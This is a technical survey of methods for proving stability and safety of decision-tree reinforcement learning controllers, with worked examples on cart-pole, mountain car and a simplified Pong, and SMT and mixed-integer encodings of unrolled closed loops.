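# Closed-loop stability and safety proofs for decision-tree reinforcement learning controllers

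## The controller, the system and the properties to be proved

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to control a system by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. Many policies are neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to analyse. A decision-tree policy is simpler. It compares one measurement at a time with a fixed threshold until it reaches a leaf, then outputs the action stored there. Trials show only how a policy behaves in the cases tested. If a mathematical model of the controlled system is also available, researchers can prove statements about the policy and the system together, for instance that a balancing pole never falls from any starting position in a given range.

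### A five-node tree

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. An action is an input the controller can apply, and the dynamics are the rule for how the state changes under each action.

In cart-pole, a standard test problem, a pole stands on a cart with a free hinge at its foot. The controller has only two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force, and must use them to keep the pole up. The state has four variables: the cart's position p and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ (in radians, zero when upright, positive when the pole leans right) and angular velocity ω. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents the usual software version, in which all four variables start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. A run fails if the pole leans more than 12° (0.2095 radians) or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

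*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) verifies a cart-pole decision tree with two test nodes and three leaves. The root tests whether θ ≤ −0.014. If so, the controller pushes left. Otherwise, the second node tests whether ω ≤ −0.201, and the controller pushes left if so and right if not.

In a plot with θ on the horizontal axis and ω on the vertical axis, the tree divides the plane into three areas. The vertical line θ = −0.014 is just left of upright, and the action is "left" for every state to the left of it. To the right of that line, the horizontal line ω = −0.201 separates the other two areas. The action is "left" below this line, where the pole is swinging left fairly fast, and "right" above it. Each area is a leaf region, the axis-aligned box of states that the tree sends to one leaf. These boxes extend to infinity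 on some sides. They place no limit on p and v, because the tree never tests those variables. Leaf regions never overlap, and together they fill the state space.

When the pole is at rest and leans slightly right, with θ = 0.01 and ω = 0, both values exceed their thresholds, so the tree outputs "right". At θ = −0.02, the root test leads directly to the output "left" for any value of ω.

### One mode per leaf

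The closed loop is the controller and the controlled system together, with each action shaping the next state and so the next action. With dynamics f and policy π, a discrete-time closed loop is

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, π(sₖ)).

If the leaf with region Rⱼ stores the constant action aⱼ, this becomes

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aⱼ) whenever sₖ lies in Rⱼ.

The policy no longer appears in the equation, which leaves a finite list of modes, one per leaf. Each mode consists of a box and the dynamics under one fixed action. The running example has three modes, two of which share the same dynamics. A prover can handle each mode with tools for systems that have no controller. The difficulty is now at the boundaries between boxes, where almost identical states, such as (θ, ω) = (0.01, −0.20) and (0.01, −0.21), receive opposite pushes. Neural-network controllers usually give similar actions in similar states, as Schilling and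 colleagues point out, and verification tools for such networks rely on this.

Leaf regions determine which action the system receives. Where that action takes the system depends on the dynamics, so a proof needs a model of them. For cart-pole, code from Google (2020) lists the standard constants: a cart of mass 1.0, a pole of mass 0.1 and half-length 0.5, and a push of force 10. With u = −1 for left and u = 1 for right, the motion of the pole follows

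ψ = (10u + 0.05 ω² sin θ) / 1.1

dω/dt = (9.8 sin θ − ψ cos θ) / (2/3 − (1/22) cos² θ).

This is the formula for angular acceleration in the appliedAI Institute's *Source code for training_classical_control.inverted_pendulum*, with those constants filled in. At θ = 0.01, ω = 0, the push to the right gives an angular acceleration of about −14.5. After 0.02 seconds, when the tree is next evaluated, ω is about −0.29, which is below −0.201, so the next push is to the left. Schilling and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying cart-pole to this quick alternation.

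Their appendix, however, prints the denominator as 2/3 + (5/11) cos² θ, and Schilling and colleagues repeat this on their conference slides. With the printed formula, the same push leaves ω at about −0.16, and the tree outputs "right" a second time. This may just be a misprint, but if the verifier used the printed formula, the theorem is about a pole that responds more slowly than the one in the standard software.

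Sometimes there is no model of the system. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a tree that played the Atari game Pong perfectly in tests. The researchers had no equations for the game, so they could not prove that the tree was correct. They checked only how far a state can change before the tree's action changes, which is a property of the tree alone.

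### Discrete steps and continuous time

Mountain car is a smaller problem whose standard model is already discrete. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb the right-hand hill directly, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The state has two variables, position x and velocity v, and the action a is 0 (accelerate left), 1 (coast) or 2 (accelerate right). The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* gives the dynamics as

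vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + 0.001(a − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3xₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + vₖ₊₁.

In each step, the slope can change the velocity by up to 2.5 times as much as the engine can. The car starts at rest between x = −0.6 and x = −0.4 and has 200 steps to reach x = 0.5. The software limits x to [−1.2, 0.6] and v to [−0.07, 0.07], and sets the velocity to zero when the car hits a wall. Schilling and colleagues give the two equations without these rules, and their proof covers starting positions from −0.505 to −0.445, which is 30% of the official starting range.

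Physical systems change continuously, but a digital controller acts on them only at intervals. The continuous-time model therefore has a differential equation, ds/dt = f(s, a), and a control period τ. The controller reads the state at times 0, τ, 2τ and so on, uses the tree to select an action, and holds that action until the next reading. For the cart-pole tree, τ is 0.02 seconds. If θ crosses −0.014 halfway through a period, the action stays the same until the period ends.

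A proof about a discrete-time model covers only the instants at which the controller reads the state. Schilling and colleagues describe a quadrotor that has to stay inside a corridor and can be inside at every reading but still leave it between readings. Time-stepping also introduces error. The standard cart-pole code uses Euler's method, which advances the angle by 0.02 times the old angular velocity. In the cart-pole example above, the angle after one Euler step is still 0.01, while the differential equation gives about 0.007. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies cart-pole trees in discrete time, Schilling and colleagues do so in continuous time, and a proof for one version does not carry over to the other.

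### Where the trees come from

VIPER (Bastani and colleagues, 2018) trains a tree to imitate a trained neural network. It repeatedly runs the current policy, records the action the network would choose in each state reached, and fits a new tree to all the records so far, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. The five-node tree came from VIPER, and Schilling and colleagues then pruned its redundant nodes by hand. SYMPOL, introduced in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024), needs no network to imitate. It adjusts the tree's thresholds, tested variables and leaf actions directly, using the same kind of gradient steps that train a network. Its trees average about 50 nodes after pruning. *In Search of Trees*, by Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, describes an exhaustive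 search over small trees whose thresholds lie on a fixed grid. The search runs the trees on a simulator from a finite set of starting states and keeps the one that reaches the goal fastest.

Neither imitation nor direct training gives a safety guarantee. SYMPOL maximises average reward. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward an imitating policy loses, but it concerns expected reward, and they acknowledge that tree-fitting falls outside the theorem's assumptions. König and colleagues took three VIPER trees and three SYMPOL trees, all with an average return of at least 490 out of 500 on cart-pole, and tried to verify each for 200 steps. None passed. One of the VIPER trees actually fails, but from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. An evaluation of 1,000 episodes would have roughly one chance in 8,000 of revealing the fault.

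### Four kinds of property

An invariance property is the claim that the system never leaves a given safe set. In practice a proof often covers a fixed number of steps n, the verified horizon:

for every s₀ in Start and every t ≤ n: sₜ is in Safe.

For cart-pole, König and colleagues define Safe as the states with |p| ≤ 2.4 and |θ| ≤ 0.2094 and aim for n = 200.

A reach-avoid property is the claim that every run reaches a goal set without first entering an unsafe set:

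for every s(0) in Start there is a time T ≤ Tmax such that s(T) is in Goal, and s(t) is not in Unsafe for any t from 0 to T.

Mountain car has this form, with no unsafe states. Cart-pole swing-up does too: the pole starts hanging down and must reach the upright position before a deadline, without the cart leaving its track. Schilling and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to verify a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging, without success.

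Boundedness for all time has no deadline or horizon. Some quantity stays within fixed limits for ever:

for every s(0) in Start and every t ≥ 0: |θ(t)| ≤ c.

Schilling and colleagues proved this for the five-node tree with c = 0.06, about 3.4°. Bastani and colleagues had written down a similar formula five years earlier, but they checked it only for the first ten steps of a linear approximation. No prover can check infinitely many steps one at a time, so proofs usually rely on an inductive invariant, a set that contains all the starting states and that the system does not leave once inside. The bound on θ does not constrain the cart. Neither the tree nor the equation for ω involves p or v, so the pole can stay up forever even if the cart leaves its track.

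Asymptotic stability is stronger still. The system has to stay close to a target state if it starts close, and it also has to converge to the target. With the target at 0:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |s(0)| < δ implies |s(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0, and s(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges. The definition in Bastani and colleagues includes only convergence. For cart-pole, asymptotic stability would mean that after any small disturbance the cart comes to rest at the centre of the track with the pole upright. The five-node tree cannot achieve this because it outputs "right" even in that state, and the push drives the system away. The same is true of any tree whose leaves contain only full pushes, so convergence proofs for cart-pole use other kinds of leaves.

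### What a verdict is worth

A verification method is sound if every property it proves holds in the model, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. Researchers usually give up completeness, but soundness is essential because without it a property could be "proved" and still not hold.

Verifiers raise false alarms mainly because they over-approximate the reachable set, which is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at a given time. This set quickly becomes too complicated to compute exactly, so a verifier computes a simpler set that contains it, such as a box. If the box contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set, and the proof is valid. If the box does contain unsafe states, the system may never reach them, in which case the counterexample is spurious. König and colleagues therefore treat a "safe" verdict as a proof and an "unsafe" verdict as possibly inaccurate.

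Better approximations would not remove the problem entirely. Schilling and colleagues proved that, without a time limit, no algorithm can decide every reach-avoid question about tree-controlled systems, even when the dynamics are so simple that the action alone determines the change in the state. In their construction, the state variables serve as counters and the leaves add or subtract one, so a large enough tree can run any computer program. Deciding whether the system ever reaches its goal then means deciding whether the program ever halts. With a fixed number of steps and the same simple dynamics, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for PSPACE-complete problems. Their algorithm is complete in a relative sense, meaning that it returns the exact reachable set if it can split sets at the tree's thresholds and move them through the dynamics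 without error. For nonlinear systems such as cart-pole, it has to approximate both operations.

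## Encoding a fixed number of steps for SMT and mixed-integer solvers

Bounded model checking tests whether a tree-controlled system satisfies a safety property for a fixed number of steps, n. Researchers write out the system over n steps as a finite set of equations and inequalities, then use a general-purpose solver to search for a run that violates the property. If the solver proves that no such run exists, the property holds for n steps.

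### The unrolled formula

An SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula with arithmetic in it true. Z3 is a widely used one. To check an invariance property for n steps, the formula needs a separate copy of the state for every step, s₀ to sₙ, and a separate action for every step, u₀ to uₙ₋₁. It has four parts, which must all hold together:

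- s₀ is in Start;
- uₜ is the action the tree outputs at sₜ, for every t from 0 to n − 1;
- sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ), for every t from 0 to n − 1;
- sₜ is outside Safe for at least one t from 0 to n.

The first three parts describe a run of the closed loop, and the last is the negation of the property. The property covers every starting state, so a single bad run refutes it. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also returns values for the variables, which give a starting state and the path from it into the unsafe region. Anyone can replay this counterexample in a simulator. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no values satisfy the formula, so there is no bad run from any of the infinitely many states in Start.

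The five-node cart-pole tree is small enough to try this by hand. Near the upright position, sin θ is close to θ, cos θ is close to 1, and the term with ω² is tiny. With these simplifications and the standard constants, one Euler step of 0.02 seconds is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.02 ωₜ

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + 0.3155 θₜ − 0.2927 uₜ.

Suppose θ₀ and ω₀ both lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The claim |θ₁| ≤ 0.05 is false, because θ₀ = 0.05 and ω₀ = 0.05 give θ₁ = 0.051. The claim |θ₂| ≤ 0.05 is true. Combining the equations gives

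θ₂ = 1.0063 θ₀ + 0.04 ω₀ − 0.0059 u₀,

so only the tree's first action matters. The pole cannot start in the leaf for ω ≤ −0.201, because ω₀ is at least −0.05. If θ₀ ≤ −0.014, the push is to the left (u₀ = −1), and θ₂ lies between about −0.046 and −0.006. Otherwise the push is to the right, and θ₂ lies between about −0.022 and 0.046. Neither range extends to 0.05 or −0.05, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

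A run visits one leaf per step, so a tree with L leaves allows up to Lⁿ sequences of leaves over n steps, or 59,049 for three leaves and ten steps. Each sequence fixes all the actions, so if the dynamics are linear, only linear inequalities remain, which computers solve quickly. An SMT solver can discard many sequences at once. When a few choices contradict each other, such as a slow start and the fast-swing leaf at step 0, it discards every sequence that contains them. Its running time depends largely on how many sequences it can discard this way.

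### The tree as a list of rules

The second part of the formula is where the tree comes in. It consists of one rule per leaf, and all the rules must hold:

(sₜ in R₁ ⇒ uₜ = a₁) and (sₜ in R₂ ⇒ uₜ = a₂) and … and (sₜ in R_L ⇒ uₜ = a_L).

The arrow means "if … then". Logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever its condition is false. Since a state lies in exactly one leaf region, all the rules but one are true automatically, and the remaining one fixes the action. For the five-node tree, the rules are

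θₜ ≤ −0.014 ⇒ uₜ = −1

θₜ > −0.014 and ωₜ ≤ −0.201 ⇒ uₜ = −1

θₜ > −0.014 and ωₜ > −0.201 ⇒ uₜ = 1.

Bastani and colleagues use rules of this kind to verify VIPER trees, combining the tree and the dynamics into one rule per region, but their paper joins the rules with "or" instead of "and". With "or", one true rule is enough, and any state outside R₁ makes the first rule true. The printed formula is therefore true for practically any pair of successive states and does not restrict the run. A reviewer pointed this out in 2018, but the paper still has the "or". An "or" would be correct if each part were "sₜ in Rⱼ and uₜ = aⱼ", because then exactly one part could be true.

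The paper's cart-pole formula contains a similar slip. It is printed as "s₀ is in the starting set *and* the pole stays up", but it should be "*if* s₀ is in the starting set, the pole stays up". Any start outside the set is a counterexample to the printed version. Neither slip can produce a false proof, since both would make the solver report a counterexample every time. Z3 returned "unsatisfiable", so the code presumably contained the correct formulas.

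### Ten steps of cart-pole

In this experiment, the controller had to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole upright, so the property limits only the pole's angle. All four state variables start in the usual range of −0.05 to 0.05. To make the problem finite and linear, Bastani and colleagues checked only ten steps and used the approximation sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B uₜ. Z3 proved the property in 1.5 seconds. In simulation, a tree with one test and two leaves was enough for a perfect score of 200. A tree of that size allows at most 1,024 leaf sequences in ten steps.

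This 2018 proof still holds for its linear model, but its value for an actual cart-pole is hard to judge because the paper does not give the angle limit, the matrices A and B, or the step length. With the usual step of 0.02 seconds, ten steps last 0.2 seconds. In the standard model, a constant push tips an upright pole past the 12° limit after about 0.17 seconds, or at the ninth step in the software's arithmetic.

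If the limit was 12°, the proof therefore rules out a tree that always pushes the same way, but little else. A controller that ignores the pole, pushing right five times and then left five times, keeps a pole that starts upright and motionless within 9° for all ten steps. It fails only when the pole starts out leaning or swinging the wrong way. The six policies that König and colleagues could not verify for 200 steps all passed for ten, and at least two of them can fail later.

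The linear approximation is less of a concern than the short horizon. With the standard constants, its error in the angular acceleration is at most about 3% for angles up to 12°. But the researchers did not bound the effect of this error on the run, so the proof does not apply to the nonlinear system. As improvements, they suggested enclosing the dynamics between upper and lower piecewise linear bounds and looking for an invariant set instead of fixing the number of steps.

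### Several trees and a linear gate

Because leaf regions are boxes, a tree needs many leaves to imitate a slanted boundary. To get slanted boundaries directly, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, combined several trees with a gate that chooses between them. For E trees, the gate gives tree i the weight

exp(gᵢ·s) / (exp(g₁·s) + … + exp(g_E·s)),

where gᵢ is a list of learned coefficients and gᵢ·s is the sum of the state variables multiplied by them. In the "hard" version of MoËT, the tree with the largest weight determines the action alone.

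Exponentials would make the formula very difficult for Z3, but the hard version does not need them. All the weights have the same denominator, and a larger input to the exponential always gives a larger output. The tree with the largest weight is therefore the one with the largest gᵢ·s, and "tree i is in charge" becomes a set of linear inequalities:

gᵢ·s ≥ gⱼ·s for every other tree j.

This step is exact. It does not help with the soft version, which uses the weights to average the outputs of all the trees.

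Vasic and colleagues reused VIPER's cart-pole property, ten steps and linear approximation, and all the hard-gated policies they tested passed. Verification took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight. The number of trees affected the time more than their depth did. One likely reason is that the gate has to compare every pair of trees at every step, and eight trees form 28 pairs while two form one.

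The best hard-gated policy for cart-pole consisted of two trees of depth zero, meaning that each tree was a single action. The whole controller is then one test, which Vasic and colleagues write out: push right if

2.18 p + 7.22 v + 20.64 θ + 25.33 ω > −1,

and left otherwise. The best VIPER tree in the same comparison had depth 6. An SMT solver can use the slanted boundary just as it is, because it is a linear inequality like any other.

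### The same formula as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, consists of linear constraints on real and whole-number variables. It cannot contain "if" or "or" directly, so binary variables, which are either 0 or 1, have to represent the choices. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Formulations*, the documentation of a commercial solver, gives the standard encoding of a tree, with one binary variable per leaf for each input. In an unrolled system, every step supplies a new input, so there is one binary per leaf and step. For one step of the five-node tree, the constraints are

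z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = 1

z₁ = 1 ⇒ θ ≤ −0.014

z₂ = 1 ⇒ θ ≥ −0.014 + ε and ω ≤ −0.201

z₃ = 1 ⇒ θ ≥ −0.014 + ε and ω ≥ −0.201 + ε

u = −z₁ − z₂ + z₃.

The first line makes the solver select exactly one leaf, and the last line gives that leaf's action. (The small number ε has to do with strict inequalities, explained below.) In general, the action is

u = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_L z_L.

Each aⱼ is a constant, so this expression and sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B uₜ are both linear. The five-node tree needs 30 binary variables for ten steps. A SYMPOL tree with 50 nodes has about 25 leaves and would need about 5,000 for 200 steps.

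**Big-M constraints.** The "if" statements still have to become inequalities. The usual method adds a large constant M, so that the second line becomes

θ ≤ −0.014 + M(1 − z₁).

If z₁ = 1, the last term is zero and the threshold applies. If z₁ = 0, the right-hand side is so large that the inequality has no effect. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024), which uses the same method for neural networks, notes that the constants must be valid bounds. For example, if θ can reach 0.5 during a run, M must be at least 0.514. A smaller M would remove possible runs from the model, and the solver could report "infeasible", the MILP counterpart of "unsatisfiable", even though a violation exists.

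An unnecessarily large M keeps the encoding correct but slows the solver. A MILP solver first solves an easier, relaxed problem in which the binaries can take fractional values, then splits it into cases until they are whole. With M = 100 and z₁ = 0.99, θ could exceed its threshold by a full radian, so the relaxed problem rules out almost nothing and the solver has to examine many cases. *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees* (2023) studies encodings of trees that allow fewer such fractional solutions. It also cites a 2020 proof by Mišić that optimising over an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. A single tree is easy because a program can check its leaves one at a time. But unrolling links n copies of the tree, and the input to each copy depends on the output of the previous one.

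A tree takes the right-hand branch only if the value is strictly above the threshold. Z3 can express this exactly, but Gurobi does not accept strict inequalities, so users have to require the value to be at least the threshold plus a chosen margin ε. Gurobi also treats a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by no more than a tolerance, which is one millionth by default. If ε = 0, a state exactly at the threshold fits both branches, and the solver may use either action. An ε above the tolerance separates the branches, but with a threshold of −0.014, no leaf then covers the values between −0.014 and −0.014 + ε.

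For a safety proof, ε = 0 is the better choice because it can only add runs to the model, so the worst outcome is a spurious counterexample. A positive ε removes runs that pass through the gap, possibly including one that fails. Rounding errors near thresholds affected the results of König and colleagues, who used a different verification method. Their verified horizons differed slightly between pruned and unpruned versions of the same cart-pole policies, because these errors depend on the tree's layout.

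The negated property, "unsafe at some step", is another choice, so it needs its own binaries. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) uses one binary per step, a big-M constraint that enforces the condition at any step whose binary is 1, and a constraint that at least one binary is 1. Cart-pole needs two binaries per step for the angle, because the pole can fall to either side. Alternatively, the solver can maximise the angle at each step. If every maximum is below the limit, the property holds, and the difference is the safety margin. For mountain car, the negated property is just a list of inequalities stating that the car is short of the goal at every step.

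**Linear leaves.** Some trees store a linear function of the state at each leaf, such as u = bⱼ·s, instead of a constant action. The sum over the leaves would then contain products of binaries and state variables. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) describes the same leaf-selection encoding for trees of this kind. To avoid the products, two big-M inequalities per leaf can force u = bⱼ·s if zⱼ = 1 and have no effect otherwise:

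bⱼ·s − M(1 − zⱼ) ≤ u ≤ bⱼ·s + M(1 − zⱼ).

An SMT formula needs no such device, because the rule "if s is in Rⱼ, then u = bⱼ·s" already consists of linear statements.

### Nonlinear dynamics

A linear approximation keeps the formula simple but changes the system. To get a proof about the original system, researchers can enclose each nonlinear term between linear bounds. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, do this for mountain car, where the only nonlinear term is cos(3x). On an interval where the cosine curves downwards, it lies above the straight line between its endpoints and below the tangent at the midpoint. For positions between −0.5 and −0.4, this gives

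0.0707 + 0.972(3x + 1.5) ≤ cos(3x) ≤ 0.2191 + 0.976(3x + 1.35).

In the formula, a new variable c replaces cos(3x) and must satisfy both inequalities. This over-approximates the cosine, so an "unsatisfiable" result also holds for the real cosine, while a counterexample may be spurious. The two lines are at most about 0.003 apart here. The dynamics multiply the cosine by 0.0025, so the uncertainty in the velocity is less than 0.00001 per step, compared with 0.001 for the engine's effect.

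The lines are further apart over a wider interval. Cutting the interval into pieces restores the precision, but the solver then has to choose both a piece and a leaf at every step. Cart-pole is harder because its equations contain sines, cosines, a squared velocity, products of these and a division.

### One formula or many small ones

Chang and colleagues wanted to verify neural networks, so their algorithm converts a network that chooses between a few actions into a tree that makes exactly the same choices. Researchers can then verify the tree and still run the network. The work later appeared as *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*. Unlike ordinary decision-tree policies, these trees test a weighted sum of the state variables at each node, as the gate in MoËT does.

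One of their examples shows why a tree is easier for a solver. A network with one hidden neuron chooses action 1 if x₁ ≤ 0.001 and action 3 otherwise. To describe the network, the formula needs an additional variable z for the neuron's output and several constraints that make z equal to the larger of x₁ and 0. The tree needs only the two rules

x₁ > 0.001 ⇒ u = 3

x₁ ≤ 0.001 ⇒ u = 1.

A larger network needs such a variable and an either-or choice for each hidden neuron, and the unrolled formula repeats them at every step.

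Chang and colleagues compared two ways of verifying these controllers. One of them, one-shot verification, is the method described so far, which uses a single formula for all T steps. Their solver combines Z3, which handles the logical choices, with Gurobi, which handles the inequalities. For mountain car, within a limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours), the solver completed up to 38 steps with the one-neuron network and 64 with the equivalent three-leaf tree. For cart-pole, it did not get beyond ten steps with any controller. Z3 took 1.5 seconds for ten steps with the VIPER tree, but that result depended on linear dynamics.

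Recursive verification divides the run into short blocks of one or two steps. The solver computes a box that contains every state the system can be in at the end of the first block. This box becomes the starting set for the next block, and so on. Each formula contains only one or two copies of the controller, so the total time grows far more slowly with the number of steps than it does when a single formula encodes the whole run.

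Splitting the steps into blocks loses information between blocks, as the linearised example from the start of this section shows. After one step, every pole that started with θ₀ > −0.014 has received a push to the right and is swinging left, with ω₁ between about −0.35 and −0.23. All the others are swinging right, with ω₁ between about 0.23 and 0.34. The smallest box around both groups allows any θ₁ between −0.051 and 0.051 with any ω₁ between −0.35 and 0.34. It therefore includes a state that never occurs in a real run, where the pole leans right by 0.051 and is still swinging right at 0.34. From that state, θ₂ would be about 0.058, so one-step blocks fail to prove |θ₂| ≤ 0.05, which the two-step formula did prove.

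Chang and colleagues used the recursive method to run 200 steps of mountain car and 25 steps of cart-pole. Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network for mountain car, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole. The speedup increased with the number of layers in the network. Converting the network to a tree always took less than a minute, although tree size increased more quickly with network size for cart-pole, which has four state variables, than for mountain car, which has two.

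These figures compare two descriptions of the same controller, and the properties used in the comparison are narrow. The mountain-car runs start at positions between −0.11 and −0.10. This interval is a twentieth as wide as the official starting range and lies entirely outside it. The cart-pole runs start with the cart and pole at rest, and the property requires the pole to be within 12° of upright only at the final step.

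## Proving that a toy Pong player never loses

Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole proof covers ten steps. In the same 2018 paper, they used Z3 to prove that a player in a simplified version of the video game Pong never loses. The ball regularly returns to the top of the screen unless the player misses it, so checking 40 steps is enough to prove the result for a game of any length.

### The rules of the game

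The ball moves inside a rectangle 30 units wide and 20 units high. It bounces off both sides, the top, and the player's paddle, which slides along the bottom. The top wall replaces Pong's opponent. If the ball reaches the bottom where there is no paddle, the game is over. There is no friction, and all bounces are elastic, so the ball never loses speed.

The state has five variables: the ball's position (x, y), its velocity (vₓ, v_y) and the position xₚ of the paddle's centre. At each step, the controller moves the paddle left, moves it right or leaves it where it is. Bastani and colleagues chose the parameters

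(x_max, y_max, v_min, v_max, L) = (30, 20, 1, 2, 4).

The ball moves at most 2 units per step in each direction and at least 1 unit per step vertically. L is half the length of the paddle, so the player loses if

y = 0 and |x − xₚ| ≥ 4.

Between bounces, each step adds vₓ to the ball's x position and v_y to its y position, and a bounce reverses the sign of one of the velocities. The game's rules are therefore linear within each region of the state space, and so are the tree's actions. This means the formula can describe the model exactly, without the linear approximation that the cart-pole proof needed.

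### From 40 steps to all time

The proof relies on a set of states to which the game keeps returning. Bastani and colleagues chose the upper half of the screen, 10 ≤ y ≤ 20, which is also where the ball starts. They asked Z3 to prove the following claim:

if s₀ is in the upper half, then sₜ is in the upper half for at least one t from 1 to 40.

If this claim is true, a ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps. The claim covers every state with the ball in the upper half, wherever the paddle is, so it applies again once the ball has returned. The ball must therefore return again within another 40 steps, and so on forever.

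Bastani and colleagues call this an inductive invariant, although the ball leaves the upper half on every round trip. The set that the system never leaves is larger and consists of all states from which the ball will be in the upper half within 40 steps.

The claim does not mention losing, but if the ball comes back up, the player cannot have lost in the meantime, because a missed ball ends the game. This reasoning holds only if the formula treats a miss as final. If a coding error let missed balls bounce off the bottom, Z3 would "prove" that a paddle that never moves always wins.

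The number of steps comes from the height of the screen and the minimum vertical speed:

⌈2 · 20 / 1⌉ = 40.

A full trip down and up again is 40 units long, and the slowest ball covers one unit per step, so the trip takes at most 40 steps. Without a minimum speed, no fixed number of steps would be enough. For example, a ball that falls from y = 10 at 0.01 units per step takes 2,000 steps to get back to that height. Even if the paddle hits this ball, Z3 would report a violation because the ball does not return within 40 steps. Elastic bounces reverse v_y without changing its size, so the proof only needs to assume the minimum speed at the start.

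Many starting states satisfy the claim trivially. For example, a ball at y = 20 falling at one unit per step is still in the upper half one step later. This does not weaken the proof, because the ball eventually crosses into the lower half, and the claim also covers the last state before it does.

Bastani and colleagues simplified the formula in two ways, which also remove these trivial cases. They considered only balls that are falling at the start, and required only that the ball is rising at some later step. A falling ball can start rising only at the paddle. It then rises to the top, bounces and falls through the upper half again. It cannot skip the upper half between two steps, because it moves at most 2 units per step. The slowest ball falls the full height in 20 steps, so about half of the 40 steps would have been enough for the simplified formula.

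### 16⁴⁰ sequences in five seconds

The tree has 15 tests and 16 leaves, for a total of 31 nodes. Over 40 steps, this allows up to 16⁴⁰ sequences of leaves, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, before counting the different ways the ball can bounce. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need more than 10³¹ years to check them all.

As in the cart-pole proof, the SMT solver rules out many sequences of leaves at once. Suppose it tries the case in which the ball hits the paddle at step 3. The ball starts at y ≥ 10 and falls at most 2 units per step, so it is still at y ≥ 4 after three steps and cannot have reached the paddle. The solver records this contradiction and never tries a hit at step 3 again. Because the contradiction involves only the ball, it holds for all 16⁴⁰ sequences.

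The game also limits the number of cases. The paddle cannot affect the ball until they meet, so the ball's starting position and velocity determine its whole path down. The ball falls for at most 20 steps and moves at most 40 units sideways in that time, so on a screen 30 units wide it can hit the side walls at most twice. Bastani and colleagues do not report how many cases Z3 examined, but every verification run for this game took just under 5 seconds.

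### A losing start and two repairs

The tree's teacher was a neural network with 600 neurons. Games stop after 250 steps, and the network achieved the maximum average score of 250 in 50 test games. The tree also played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a starting state from which it loses. The ball starts near the edge of the screen (on the right, according to the slides by Bastani and colleagues), and the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The neural network did not lose from this state, but the researchers could not tell whether it would lose from others.

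Test games can easily miss such a fault. A round trip takes 20 to 40 steps, so the ball comes down only about 6 to 12 times in 250 steps.

Bastani and colleagues do not give the paddle's speed, but their later proofs imply that it is high. The starting set, as printed, restricts the ball's height but not the paddle's position. The ball could therefore start at y = 10 beside the right-hand wall, falling straight down at 2 units per step, with the paddle's centre at the left-hand wall. The ball lands after five steps, and the paddle has to move more than 26 units to hit it, so a tree can avoid losing from this state only if the paddle moves more than 5 units per step. (Alternatively, the code may have restricted the paddle's starting position, although the paper does not mention this.) A paddle that moves in such large steps can easily overshoot the ball, which would explain why it moves back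 and forth.

Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample by hand and found two ways to remove it. The tree was choosing a clearly bad action in one region of the state space, so the first repair added a node at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. The second repair changed the game by making the paddle one unit longer, which increases L from 4 to 9/2. They reran Z3 after each repair, and it proved both times that no losing start remained.

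A reviewer asked Bastani and colleagues why lengthening the paddle was preferable to changing the policy, and whether there could be more counterexamples. The published paper includes both repairs and repeats the proof for each, which rules out further counterexamples. Only changing the policy produces a tree that never loses the original game, since the proof for the longer paddle applies to an easier game.

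Still, the second proof limits how large the original fault could be. The tree does not take paddle length as an input, so it moves the longer paddle exactly as it moves the original until the original first misses. Since the longer paddle never misses, the original must have missed by less than half a unit.

Both repairs required a person to understand the counterexample. König and colleagues have since automated this step by retraining trees on the states from which verification fails.

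### Atari Pong and local robustness

Bastani and colleagues also extracted a tree for the Atari version of Pong, in which the player faces an opponent and the score ranges from −21 to 21. This tree has 769 nodes and scored a perfect 21, but they could not prove that it always wins because they had no model of the game.

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* why such models are hard to obtain. An Atari game's state consists of 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers, and the rules for updating it are hidden inside the emulator, the program that imitates the console. The researchers therefore ran neural-network players in the emulator from 30 starting states and followed every run to its end. Because the games and players were deterministic, this checked those 30 states exactly, but it didn't cover any other starting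 states, while the toy Pong proof covers infinitely many.

The Atari Pong tree poses another difficulty because its inputs describe the ball and the player's own paddle but not the opponent's. Even with the correct rules, these inputs would not determine where the ball goes after the opponent's turn.

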